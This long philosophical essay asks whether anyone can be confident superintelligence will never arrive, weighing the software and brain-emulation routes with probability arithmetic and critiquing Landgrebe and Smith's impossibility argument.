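# Can anyone be confident that superintelligence will never arrive?

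## Stating the claim and the two denials behind it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Writers have argued since the 1960s over whether people will ever build one, and the debate is now mostly about two ways of doing it. The software route is to design or train computer programs until one is capable enough. The emulation route is to copy a human brain into a computer, run the copy and build on it. Someone who is sure that superintelligence will never arrive must therefore deny both that any software people design will ever become superintelligent and that anyone will ever copy a human brain into a computer and build on the copy. Even an excellent argument for one denial can leave the other unsupported.

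### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which an online reading group summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across nearly every field people care about. This leaves it a little unclear which humans he means. His earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was stricter. It required an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and Bostrom counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creative work in science. A chess program doesn't qualify, however strong, and neither would a machine that was better at proving theorems than every living mathematician but hopeless at negotiating. Bostrom left open what the intellect is made of (a computer,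 a network of computers, cultured brain tissue) and whether it has any experiences. Someone who thinks a machine will never feel anything may well be right, but that belief doesn't rule out superintelligence.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses a ladder with three rungs. "AI" in his sense is a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is much more than the everyday word means; human-level AI is the clearer name. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (A listener at one of his talks complained, on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define any of the three. In the paper he does.)

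"Never" is easier to defend the higher the level of intelligence a sceptic is denying. A person who denies only AI++ can accept AI+, and with it a machine that out-thinks every scientist alive. Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" seems to fall somewhere between AI+ and AI++. Some of the best-known arguments for "never" target a lower level than either. Chalmers mentions J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who all argued that no computing machine could even match the human mind.

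### The two routes

The software route includes several methods. Chalmers lists direct programming, in which people write the whole program themselves, perhaps with a database of facts about the world; machine learning, in which people write a learning procedure and the system gains its abilities from exposure to the right environment; and artificial evolution, in which people vary a population of programs, keep the best and repeat. He doubts that direct programming will work but doesn't rule out the other two. In The Conversation in 2014, Bostrom added programs that borrow a few basic principles from the brain without copying its biological detail, and programs that mathematicians work out from first principles. Denying the software route is a very broad claim, because it rules out all of these methods and any that nobody has thought of yet.

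The most natural argument for such a broad claim is that nobody understands minds well enough to program one, and perhaps nobody ever will. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) granted that the problem might be "too difficult for human brains ever to solve" before arguing against this view.

People took an interest in emulation largely because it avoids this difficulty. In the procedure Bostrom described for The Conversation, technicians freeze a brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and pass the slices under an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software then traces the neurons and extracts a three-dimensional map of their connections. Programmers combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a large enough computer.

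The standard account is Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They separate emulation from simulation, and the difference can be put exactly. Write the brain's state at time t as x(t), its input as I, and the rule that carries it to the next moment as f, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)).

A second rule, g, turns the state into behaviour: O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X and rules F and G. The model is a simulation of the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is also an emulation if F is the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A chatbot trained on one woman's letters might simulate her correspondence rather well, but an emulation of her would have to produce the letters by the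 steps her brain takes.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding. Even a circuit of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy then does something the original might equally well have done.

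Their central hypothesis is that emulation has "little need for whole-system understanding". The builders need a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment. One can know how a patch of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals without knowing why it is wired that way or how it contributes to intelligence. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes the result as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". A commenter under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* compared it to theft. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology locked up nearby, people who got good at picking locks could suddenly have nanotechnology without inventing it.

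This is a bit generous, because the local rules are themselves a kind of understanding, and someone has to discover them for every relevant type of cell. But understanding neurons is a more tractable problem than understanding thought. So the sceptic's best reason against software, that people will never work out how minds work, is a weak objection to emulation, which doesn't require them to. She needs a second reason, about scanning, cells or computing power, and she may have one. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call emulation "only a theoretical technology", and they point out that even if everything a brain does is computable in principle, the computation might not be feasible on any real machine. Progress since 2008 is a question for later, as is the step from a copied human mind, which is only as clever as the person it came from, to a more intelligent one.

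### Where the argument from several routes came from

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the first piece in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes that condition when it quotes Good, but many others omit it. Good's passage doesn't depend on how the first machine comes about, so later writers can group the possible routes together, since any route that produces a good enough designer of machines would do.

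By 2000, Bostrom had described two routes to machine intelligence: learning how the brain works and building software on the same principles, or, in a more "science-fiction-like" alternative, using tiny machines to take a preserved brain apart and record every neuron and synapse. He added that there might be faster ways nobody had thought of. In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom tried to turn the second idea into engineering. They thought emulation had one advantage over AI as a research programme, in that its goal was well defined, while AI researchers had no clear measure of how far they were from success.

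Chalmers put the argument into numbered premises. The premises of his emulation argument are that the human brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it, and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. He also gave an evolutionary argument. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The two arguments rest on different facts, so refuting one does not refute the other. Chalmers numbered the premises so that readers could see exactly what an opponent has to deny, and ask what follows from denying it. Splitting "never" into two denials applies the same method to the sceptic's claim.

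Bostrom's book followed, and its second chapter, "Paths to superintelligence", lists five: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. According to *SRG 4*, the reading group's next instalment, he concludes that because there are many possible paths, we can be more confident of getting there eventually. In the article for The Conversation, he wrote of "several paths of development that should get there eventually", though he did not know which would be first.

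A commenter under *SRG 4* objected, "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." Both points are worth taking seriously. If one obstacle blocked every path, five paths would be no better than one, so it matters whether the reasons for thinking each path is closed are different. How much it matters can be calculated. Bostrom's own verdicts also shorten the list of paths.

### The routes through biology

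He thinks brain-computer interfaces are unlikely to produce superintelligence. According to *SRG 4*, his reasons are that implants carry serious health risks, that eyes and ears are already hard to improve on for taking in information, and that the bottleneck is probably elsewhere in the brain. Sending thoughts directly from one brain to another also looks infeasible, because each brain stores concepts in its own format.

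Improved biological cognition is taken more seriously. Nutrition offers modest gains, but genetics might offer large ones, for instance through iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single generation, or "spell-checking", which removes the mutations found throughout present human genomes. Bostrom thinks such techniques might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. According to *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, he allows that this alone could amount to a weak form of superintelligence. Chalmers is less optimistic. He expects the speed of biological tissue, and perhaps the architecture of the brain, to set limits, and he suspects that enhancement which keeps a biological core will be at best a first stage.

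In 1998 Bostrom said that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". By 2014 he allowed that a large, well-connected system of people might become a superintelligence, and named the internet as a candidate.

A strict "never" has to deny all of this as well. That may not be hard to defend if superintelligence means an intellect that *greatly* exceeds the best humans. The indirect effect is harder to deal with. Bostrom told readers of The Conversation that enhanced humans would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. So the denial about software also has to cover software written by programmers who may be much cleverer than anyone now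 living.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that superintelligence "isn't going to happen" may mean any of four things.

- **Not soon.** It will not arrive within some stretch of time, say thirty years. This is a claim about dates.
- **Not with today's methods.** The techniques now in use will not get there, whatever other techniques might do.
- **Probably never.** It is more likely than not that no date will ever be the date.
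- **Certainly never.** The same, held with great confidence.

The last two differ in the credence they require, meaning how probable a person takes a claim to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow thinks rain and no rain equally likely. "Probably never" requires a credence in "never" above 0.5. Hardly anyone would claim a full 1, so a fair threshold for great confidence is 0.95 or more, though the exact figure is a convention. That leaves at most 0.05 for superintelligence arriving by any route, with any method, in any century. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in "never" is a real sceptic, but still gives superintelligence a nearly one in three chance of arriving.

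Rejecting "certainly never" doesn't commit anyone to thinking that superintelligence is coming, let alone soon. Someone who gives its arrival a probability of 0.2 has rejected it. Bostrom complained in The Conversation that some reviewers credited him with strong opinions about timing that he didn't have, as though everyone had to believe either that machines are stupid or that true AI is imminent. "Never" could also come true even if both routes were open, because a catastrophe or a ban could keep people from building what they could have built. Chalmers calls such things "defeaters" and attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each of his premises.

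The usual mistake is to argue for "not soon" and conclude "never". The evidence offered is usually the field's poor forecasting record. According to Chalmers's list, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and in 1996 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted a singularity (an intelligence explosion like Good's) by 2021. Suppose that in 1965 someone gave a probability of 0.2 to arrival by 2000, 0.6 to arrival later, and 0.2 to never. When 2000 passes without an arrival, she rules out the first option and rescales the others, so "later" rises to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and "never" to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. "Never" is now more probable than it was, but "later" is still three times as likely. Because a missed date alone doesn't favour "never" over "later", she would need other evidence that does to reach 0.95 credence in "never".

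The reasons a prediction failed can be more informative than the date it missed. Chalmers concedes that many of the optimistic predictions were reasonable at the time, so their failure should change our beliefs significantly. If method after method fails for the same deep reason, that is some evidence that superintelligence will never arrive. But judgments about methods can become outdated. In 1998 Bostrom judged that backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks, worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that. Engineers now use it to train models with billions of adjustable connections.

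Chalmers, for example, kept the claims separate. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but in the next sentence he put the chance of it arriving before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

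## How the two denials combine into one probability

The probability that both routes fail cannot be higher than the probability that a particular one fails, and it is usually lower. How much lower depends on how much the futures in which each route works overlap. Suppose a sceptic gives software and emulation each a 0.1 chance of ever reaching superintelligence. If there is no future in which both work, the chance that at least one works is 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for "never". If they work in exactly the same futures, that chance is only 0.1, which leaves 0.9.

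In symbols, let a be her credence that software never suffices and b her credence that emulation never does. Her credence in both then lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b).

These limits go back to George Boole in 1854, and they hold however the two failures are connected. If the failures are independent, meaning that learning about one wouldn't change her credence in the other, her joint credence is the product ab. For a = b = 0.9, the product is 0.81, close to the bottom of the range.

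Great confidence in "never" means 0.95 or more. If the two denials fail independently, she needs about 0.975 in each, since 0.975 × 0.975 is roughly 0.95. That leaves a one in forty chance of superintelligence from all the software anyone will ever write, and another one in forty from emulation. She needs practically the same figure if the failures overlap as little as possible. A strong link between the failures would help her more, and if they overlapped completely, 0.95 in each would be enough. But if she has only 0.8 in one denial, her credence in the pair can't exceed 0.8, however sure she is of the other.

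### Emulation's chances once software has failed

There is an exact way to write the joint probability that doesn't assume independence:

P(both fail) = P(software fails) × P(emulation fails, given that software has failed).

So we need to know how likely emulation is to fail if software has failed for good. If a and b are both 0.9, that probability can be anything from 0.89 to 1, which is why the probability that both fail ranges from 0.80 to 0.90.

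The plain b is also a poor input because it includes futures in which software reaches superintelligence and nobody ever bothers to emulate a brain. Those futures don't support the claim that superintelligence will never arrive.

The reason software failed should determine how much its failure changes her mind about emulation. One possible reason is that human minds can do things that neither standard computers nor AI can, as the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. Chalmers saw little reason to believe this, but if Bringsjord is right, a brain copied into an ordinary computer will fail along with every other program.

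Some made-up numbers illustrate the effect of a shared cause. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that no computer can do what a mind does. If the claim is false, she gives each route a 0.4 chance of failing anyway, independently of the other. Each route then fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. The probability that both fail is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.41, not the 0.34 she would get by multiplying 0.58 by itself. Learning that software had failed should raise her credence that emulation fails from 0.58 to 0.41/0.58, or about 0.71.

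Now suppose software fails because people never find the design. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued in the same symposium that finding it would take complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Emulation largely avoids this difficulty, and Chalmers added that the theory could come later, once people had an emulation to experiment on. If he is right, she learns rather little about emulation from this kind of failure, and the conditional probability stays near the unconditional one.

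Other reasons fall in between. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, suggested that the brain might be too complex to copy and evolution too complex to imitate. That would count against emulation and one software method, artificial evolution, but not obviously against machine learning.

AI that never reaches superintelligence may still become good enough to help people trace neurons and interpret brain scans. So if software research ran for centuries and then stalled, people would probably have excellent tools for mapping brains, which should make emulation less likely to fail. But the failure of software could also be a bad sign for emulation. A commenter under *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* pointed out that there is a continuum between borrowing a few principles from the brain and copying it in detail, and guessed that what people learned from brains would speed up AI before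 anyone finished an emulation. If that guess is right and software has failed for good, the study of brains can't have yielded very much. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### The full formula

Even if a route to superintelligence is open, what Chalmers calls defeaters could make "never" true. He divides them into situational defeaters, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a lack of interest or a decision not to build. A defeater that holds forever is a lasting stop. Emulation might also succeed but never lead beyond human-level minds. A full estimate therefore needs four credences, each of which takes the earlier ones into account.

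| Symbol | Credence that | Assuming that |
|---|---|---|
| d | a lasting stop keeps superintelligence from being built | (nothing) |
| s | software designed by people never suffices | there is no lasting stop |
| e | emulation fails | there is no lasting stop and software never suffices |
| k | emulation never leads to superintelligence | all of that, except that people do achieve emulation |

Start with the lasting stop. With probability d it happens, and "never" is true whatever else people could have done. With probability 1 − d it doesn't, and "never" then requires software to fail, which has probability s. After that there are two ways for "never" to come true. Emulation fails, with probability e, or people achieve it, with probability 1 − e, and it never leads any further, with probability k. Putting these together gives

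P(never) = d + (1 − d) · s · [e + (1 − e)k].

Software written by biologically enhanced people counts under s, but software written by emulated people counts under k, since it wouldn't exist without the emulation.

If k is 1, so that emulations are certain to lead nowhere, the bracket equals 1 and e drops out, so a sceptic who is sure of that doesn't need to argue about scanners. If k and d are both 0, the formula reduces to s · e, the product of the probabilities of her two original denials. Whatever the values of e and k, P(never) can't be higher than d + (1 − d)s. So unless a lasting stop is quite likely, someone who gives software a real chance can't be confident of "never", however hopeless she thinks emulation is.

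The formula has no term for superintelligence through biology alone, organisations, or some method nobody has thought of. Each would multiply the second part by another factor no greater than 1, so leaving them out makes "never" look a little more probable than it should.

### "Never" covers unlimited time

Each of these failures has to last forever, and that makes s and e harder to estimate than they look. Let h₁ be the chance that software succeeds in the first year from now, h₂ the chance that it succeeds in the second year if it failed in the first, and so on. The chance of perpetual failure is the product

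(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If every h is 0.001, the probability of failure is 0.37 after a thousand years and less than 0.01 after five thousand, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The product stays above zero only if the h's have a finite sum. For example, suppose the chance of success is 0.1 in the coming century and halves in every century after that. The chances add up to 0.2, and the probability of perpetual failure is about 0.81.

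It isn't enough for the chances to fall. They have to fall fast, as a calculation by Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, illustrates. He was forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He began with a rule due to Laplace: after N failures in a row, and with no other information, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (N + 1)/(N + 2). Counting each year since 1956 as a failed attempt, he had 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of failure in the next year was 65/66, then 66/67, and so on. The chance of failing in every year to 2036 was

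65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 = 65/82, or about 0.8.

The yearly chance of success falls here from 1/66 to 1/67 to 1/68, but these fractions have an infinite sum, so the probability of no success keeps falling towards zero. It is 0.06 after a thousand years and below 0.01 after ten thousand. Davidson thought Laplace's rule much too optimistic, since it implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research. He preferred a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, which only slows the decline. In all these models AGI eventually arrives, provided that people keep increasing the effort without limit.

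To allow for "never", Davidson had to add it as a separate hypothesis. He gave an initial weight of 0.2 to AGI being impossible and calculated how far 64 years of failure should raise it. Those failures were certain if AGI is impossible, and had a probability of about 0.61 if AGI is possible and the first-year chance was 1/100. The weight on "impossible" therefore rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61), or 0.29. With a first-year chance of 1/1000 it rises only to 0.21. With 1/10 it rises to 0.67, which Davidson took as a reason to distrust such a high first-year chance. He left out evidence about how close AI had come, so these numbers reflect only the record of failure, which was weak evidence that AGI is impossible.

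In his model, every hypothesis on which AGI is possible ends in arrival, so all of the credence in "never" comes from the weight on "impossible". A sceptic could also argue that the yearly chance of success will fall quickly towards zero, perhaps because researchers run out of ideas. But an obstacle that only makes success unlikely in any given year isn't enough to support "never".

She can fairly reply that a constant yearly chance is often the wrong model. It suits a lottery, where each draw is independent of the others. But the laws of physics don't change from year to year, and if they rule out superintelligence, more years of trying won't help. Suppose her credence is 0.3 that superintelligence is impossible and 0.7 that it is possible with a yearly chance of 0.01. The overall chance of success in the first year is then 0.007. If she treated 0.007 as constant, she would conclude that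 the probability of "never" is zero, when her own credences imply that it is 0.3.

The model also fails when the work has to go through stages. Davidson simulated a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and the yearly chance of success started very low, rose to a peak and then slowly declined. A commenter under *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of his method, went further and denied that it makes sense to talk of a "first trial" for AGI. Davidson defends the simple model by arguing that his choice of inputs drives the results, and that after a few decades the two versions agreed to within a factor of about two. This seems a reasonable defence of a forecast for 2036, but it is less reassuring about "never", which depends entirely on how the yearly chances behave in the far future.

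Unlimited time affects d as well. A lasting stop prevents superintelligence only if it comes first. If a route is open, with a constant yearly chance h of success and a constant yearly chance q of a lasting stop, the stop comes first with probability q/(q + h). This probability rises as h falls, because slower progress leaves more time for a stop. With h at 0.01 and q at 0.002, it is one in six.

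### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose the sceptic has an argument that superintelligence is flatly impossible. It would be natural for her to put "never" at 1. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why she shouldn't. They were writing about disasters, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, for which experts calculate tiny probabilities. Such a calculation gives the probability of the disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability anyone actually wants is

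P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A),

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and even if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. An argument that X is impossible makes the first term zero and leaves the second as it was.

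For the sceptic, let r be the credence she would have in "never" if her argument turned out to be flawed. Then

P(never) = P(A) + r · (1 − P(A)).

If she is 0.8 sure of the argument and r is 0.3, she should be 0.86 sure of "never". To reach 0.95 with the same r, she must be about 0.93 sure of the argument. Arguments about a single route can also be wrong, so s, e and k should each allow for that before anyone multiplies them.

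Retraction rates give a rough idea of how often good-looking arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Error rates like that would hardly matter to someone aiming for 0.95, but philosophical arguments about what minds can do surely fail more often than published biomedical papers.

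Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in an argument's background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, but his theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one isotope of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Similarly, an argument that superintelligence is impossible may rest on a correct theorem about the limits of computers but misapply it to brains.

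A second, independent argument reduces the doubt only if it supports the same conclusion as the first. Suppose the sceptic has two independent arguments, each 0.9 likely to be sound, and each would rule out both routes, software and emulation. The chance that at least one is sound is 0.99. But if one argument rules out only software and the other only emulation, she needs both to be sound, and the chance of that is 0.81. Chalmers has an easier task than the sceptic, because "one sound argument" for human-level AI is enough for his first premise.

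As Ord and colleagues point out, the effect is symmetric. Someone who is 0.99 sure that superintelligence will arrive should make the same allowance as a sceptic and lower that probability.

### The dangers of splitting

Multiplying several credences together is itself risky. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and so about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

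Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that tend to occur together. People forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having gone well. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who lists enough stages can make almost anything look improbable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a more cautious version, grants that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start. It argues that his error was to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have only even odds at each of the next two.

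The same trick works against a sceptic about superintelligence. Suppose someone lists ten routes to it and asks how confident she is that each will fail, and she says 0.9 every time to avoid sounding dogmatic. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, so her questioner concludes that she must think superintelligence will probably arrive. But several of the routes may be the same one under different names, and if nine have failed, the tenth is probably more likely to fail than it first seemed. Splitting "arrival" into many routes inflates its estimated probability for the same reasons that splitting Trump's nomination into many stages deflated his estimated chances.

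She can also make the mistake herself. Emulation needs scanning, software that turns the scans into a model, and a computer to run it on. If she gives each a 0.5 chance and multiplies, emulation's chance of success falls to 0.125. But if people have scanned a whole human brain in enough detail, somebody has spent a great deal of money on the project, and the remaining steps should then have a better than even chance.

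Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. The programmer Jeff Kaufman thinks that goes too far. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of his own chances of revival after cryonics (freezing a body in the hope of restoring it later) "absolutely ridiculous". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) replied that he had made every probability conditional and had said so in a footnote, and that he had looked for other routes to revival and found none worth counting. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will complete a purchase by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and do better than by guessing the total. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, someone who had forecast for the Good Judgement Project, a team in a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time.

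Kaufman seems right that the method is sound when people avoid the mistakes, and the formula for "never" has only four inputs, each of them conditional. But he conceded Yudkowsky's point that it is very hard to imagine the earlier steps have already happened and change one's mind as much as one would on actually seeing them, and he called this "a real downside". The difficulty is greatest for e. To estimate it, the sceptic has to picture a future in which people have tried every kind of software they could think of and all of it has fallen short, and then ask what they would have learned about minds along the way. It is much easier to picture the present day with software ruled out, but that omits whatever they would have learned.

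## Testing arguments that would rule out both routes

A sceptic with a single sound argument against both routes could skip most of this arithmetic. She wouldn't have to judge whether emulation would work if software had failed, because the same obstacle would stop both. People have looked for such an obstacle in mathematics, logic, the nature of the mind, and the fact that we find ourselves human.

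### The argument from complex systems

The most thorough recent attempt comes from Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022, argue that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone that of a person. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a second edition, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defended it against its critics. Slightly simplified, it has four premises:

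1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system in software, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human nervous system is a complex system.

If all four are true, human-level AI is impossible, and so is superintelligence. They use "emulation" to mean any program that imitates what the nervous system does, which is closer to what Sandberg and Bostrom call simulation. The argument is therefore supposed to cover language models as well as scanned brains, and they extend it to every kind of AI software anyone might invent.

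In their technical sense, a complex system exchanges energy with its surroundings, behaves differently in different contexts, evolves, and has no fixed set of possible states. They count all organisms and most of inanimate nature as complex systems.

Landgrebe and Smith also specify what they mean by "impossible". They claim that the obstacle is mathematical, which is stronger than saying that something is impossible with today's technology or would break the laws of physics. They compare it to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually stop. No algorithm can do this for every program, and better data or faster hardware makes no difference to a problem of that kind.

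### Ergodicity

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nobody can model a complex system, which Landgrebe and Smith support mainly with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all the possible cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble devised by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the expected gain is 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she started with, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after a hundred rounds, while the average wealth is about $13,150 because a few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money.

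A machine learning procedure adjusts a model until its average error on past examples is small. That average is a good guide to future errors only if future examples come from the same distribution as the past ones. They argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the distribution keeps changing, and a model with an excellent record may fail on future examples.

This is a fair warning, but a model without a guarantee may still work. Some non-ergodic processes are also easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two bent coins at random and tosses it forever. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Averaged across all possible sequences, half the tosses are heads, but any one sequence settles at 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. Anyone who watches twenty tosses will be almost certain which coin it is, and can then predict the rest as well as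 the coin's randomness allows. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, and a beginner could program it in a few lines. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system, so non-ergodicity isn't what makes real systems impossible to model. They need the further claim that human behaviour has too little regularity for any model to capture, and no theorem establishes that.

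### What a computer could do in principle

Two general results seem to count against Landgrebe and Smith. First, mathematicians proved around 1990 that a neural network with a single hidden layer, if large enough, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network must come very close to it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show how to find that network by training. They add that it applies to fixed functions and bounded inputs, while people live in a changing, open-ended world, and that it assumes there is a stable function to approximate, which they deny. They are right that the theorem doesn't prove human-level AI is possible, but this doesn't establish their premise that there is no such function.

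The other result is a conjecture by the physicist David Deutsch, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had to introduce the quantum computer because ordinary computers can't meet this standard. If the principle is true, and the brain is a finite physical system, then a computer could in principle simulate a brain.

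Landgrebe and Smith point out that nobody has proved the principle. They add that a simulation would need the equations for the brain's dynamics, the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with. Nobody has this information or could collect it. But they concede that "We do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known".

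This is a different kind of impossibility from the one in their book. No amount of data would make the halting problem solvable, but on this account the brain would be computable if people had the data. The lack of data seems to be a technical obstacle, perhaps a permanent one, and its seriousness depends on how much detail a working copy of the brain needs. If every particle matters, Landgrebe and Smith are clearly right. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard, which requires only that a copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, might require far less detail.

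They also reply that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path through a non-ergodic process and wouldn't predict the open world around it. This objection is odd because a living person also follows only one path. A simulated physicist who couldn't forecast next month's weather would be no less capable than the original.

### Whether anyone needs to emulate a brain

Smith's colleague William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, reviewed the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He rejects the premise that emulating the nervous system is the only way to reach human-level intelligence. Human abilities cover a wide range, and AI researchers only need to build something that falls within it, by whatever method works. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who thinks a ladder is the only way to the moon and correctly observes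 that no ladder is long enough.

They do discuss and reject other strategies in the book, but their broad use of "emulation" makes the premise ambiguous. If it means copying how the nervous system works, the premise is doubtful, because engineers may find another design. If it means building anything that performs as well as a person, the premise is true by definition, but then it's unclear why the builders would need a model of the nervous system in particular.

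Rapaport also asks whether the claim that people "cannot" model complex systems means that no known method will do it or that no method ever could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but give evidence for the weaker one. They survey existing methods, cite Feynman and Heisenberg as having concluded that no breakthrough would come, and argue that such a breakthrough would have to go further than the invention of calculus. This may well be true, but it is a judgment about difficulty, and the invention of calculus shows that people can make major breakthroughs. Rapaport finds nothing in the book comparable to the proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

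Rapaport adds that every model leaves things out, and that nobody could act otherwise. A balloonist, for example, doesn't track each atom of gas in the balloon. People misunderstand puns and respond badly in emergencies, so a machine with partial models might still do about as well as a person. Rapaport is a little unfair to read the book's "adequate" as "perfect", since Landgrebe and Smith define an adequate model as one that would let engineers build a system that meets its requirements. But the requirement is to cope roughly as well as people do, and Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown that partial models can't achieve that.

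### Copying something without predicting it

Even if people had to copy the brain, they might not need to predict what it will do. A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, moves so chaotically that nobody can forecast its position a few minutes ahead. But people can still build a second one, or write a program that applies the laws of motion in small steps. The copy won't repeat the original's exact movements, but it will move the way double pendulums move. Similarly, if programmers had the local rules for a brain's parts, they could find out what the whole does by running the copy.

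One of Landgrebe and Smith's own examples counts against their premise that engineers must be able to predict whatever they build. The engineers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, set up a learning procedure, and the program arrived at strategies that were not in the games they had supplied. The engineers had no model that predicted those strategies. Landgrebe and Smith object that Go has fixed rules and an easily described set of positions, so success there needn't carry over to the open world. That seems right, but AlphaGo is still a counterexample to the premise.

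Their best reply is that single neurons are complex systems too, so we can no more work out the rules for each neuron than we can forecast the whole brain. People can at least test this by comparing models of cells with real cells.

### How a brain copes

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, who hold that everything in the mind obeys the laws of physics. They also hold that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that intelligence is this ability. So at least one physical system, the brain, already copes with a world that they think nobody can model.

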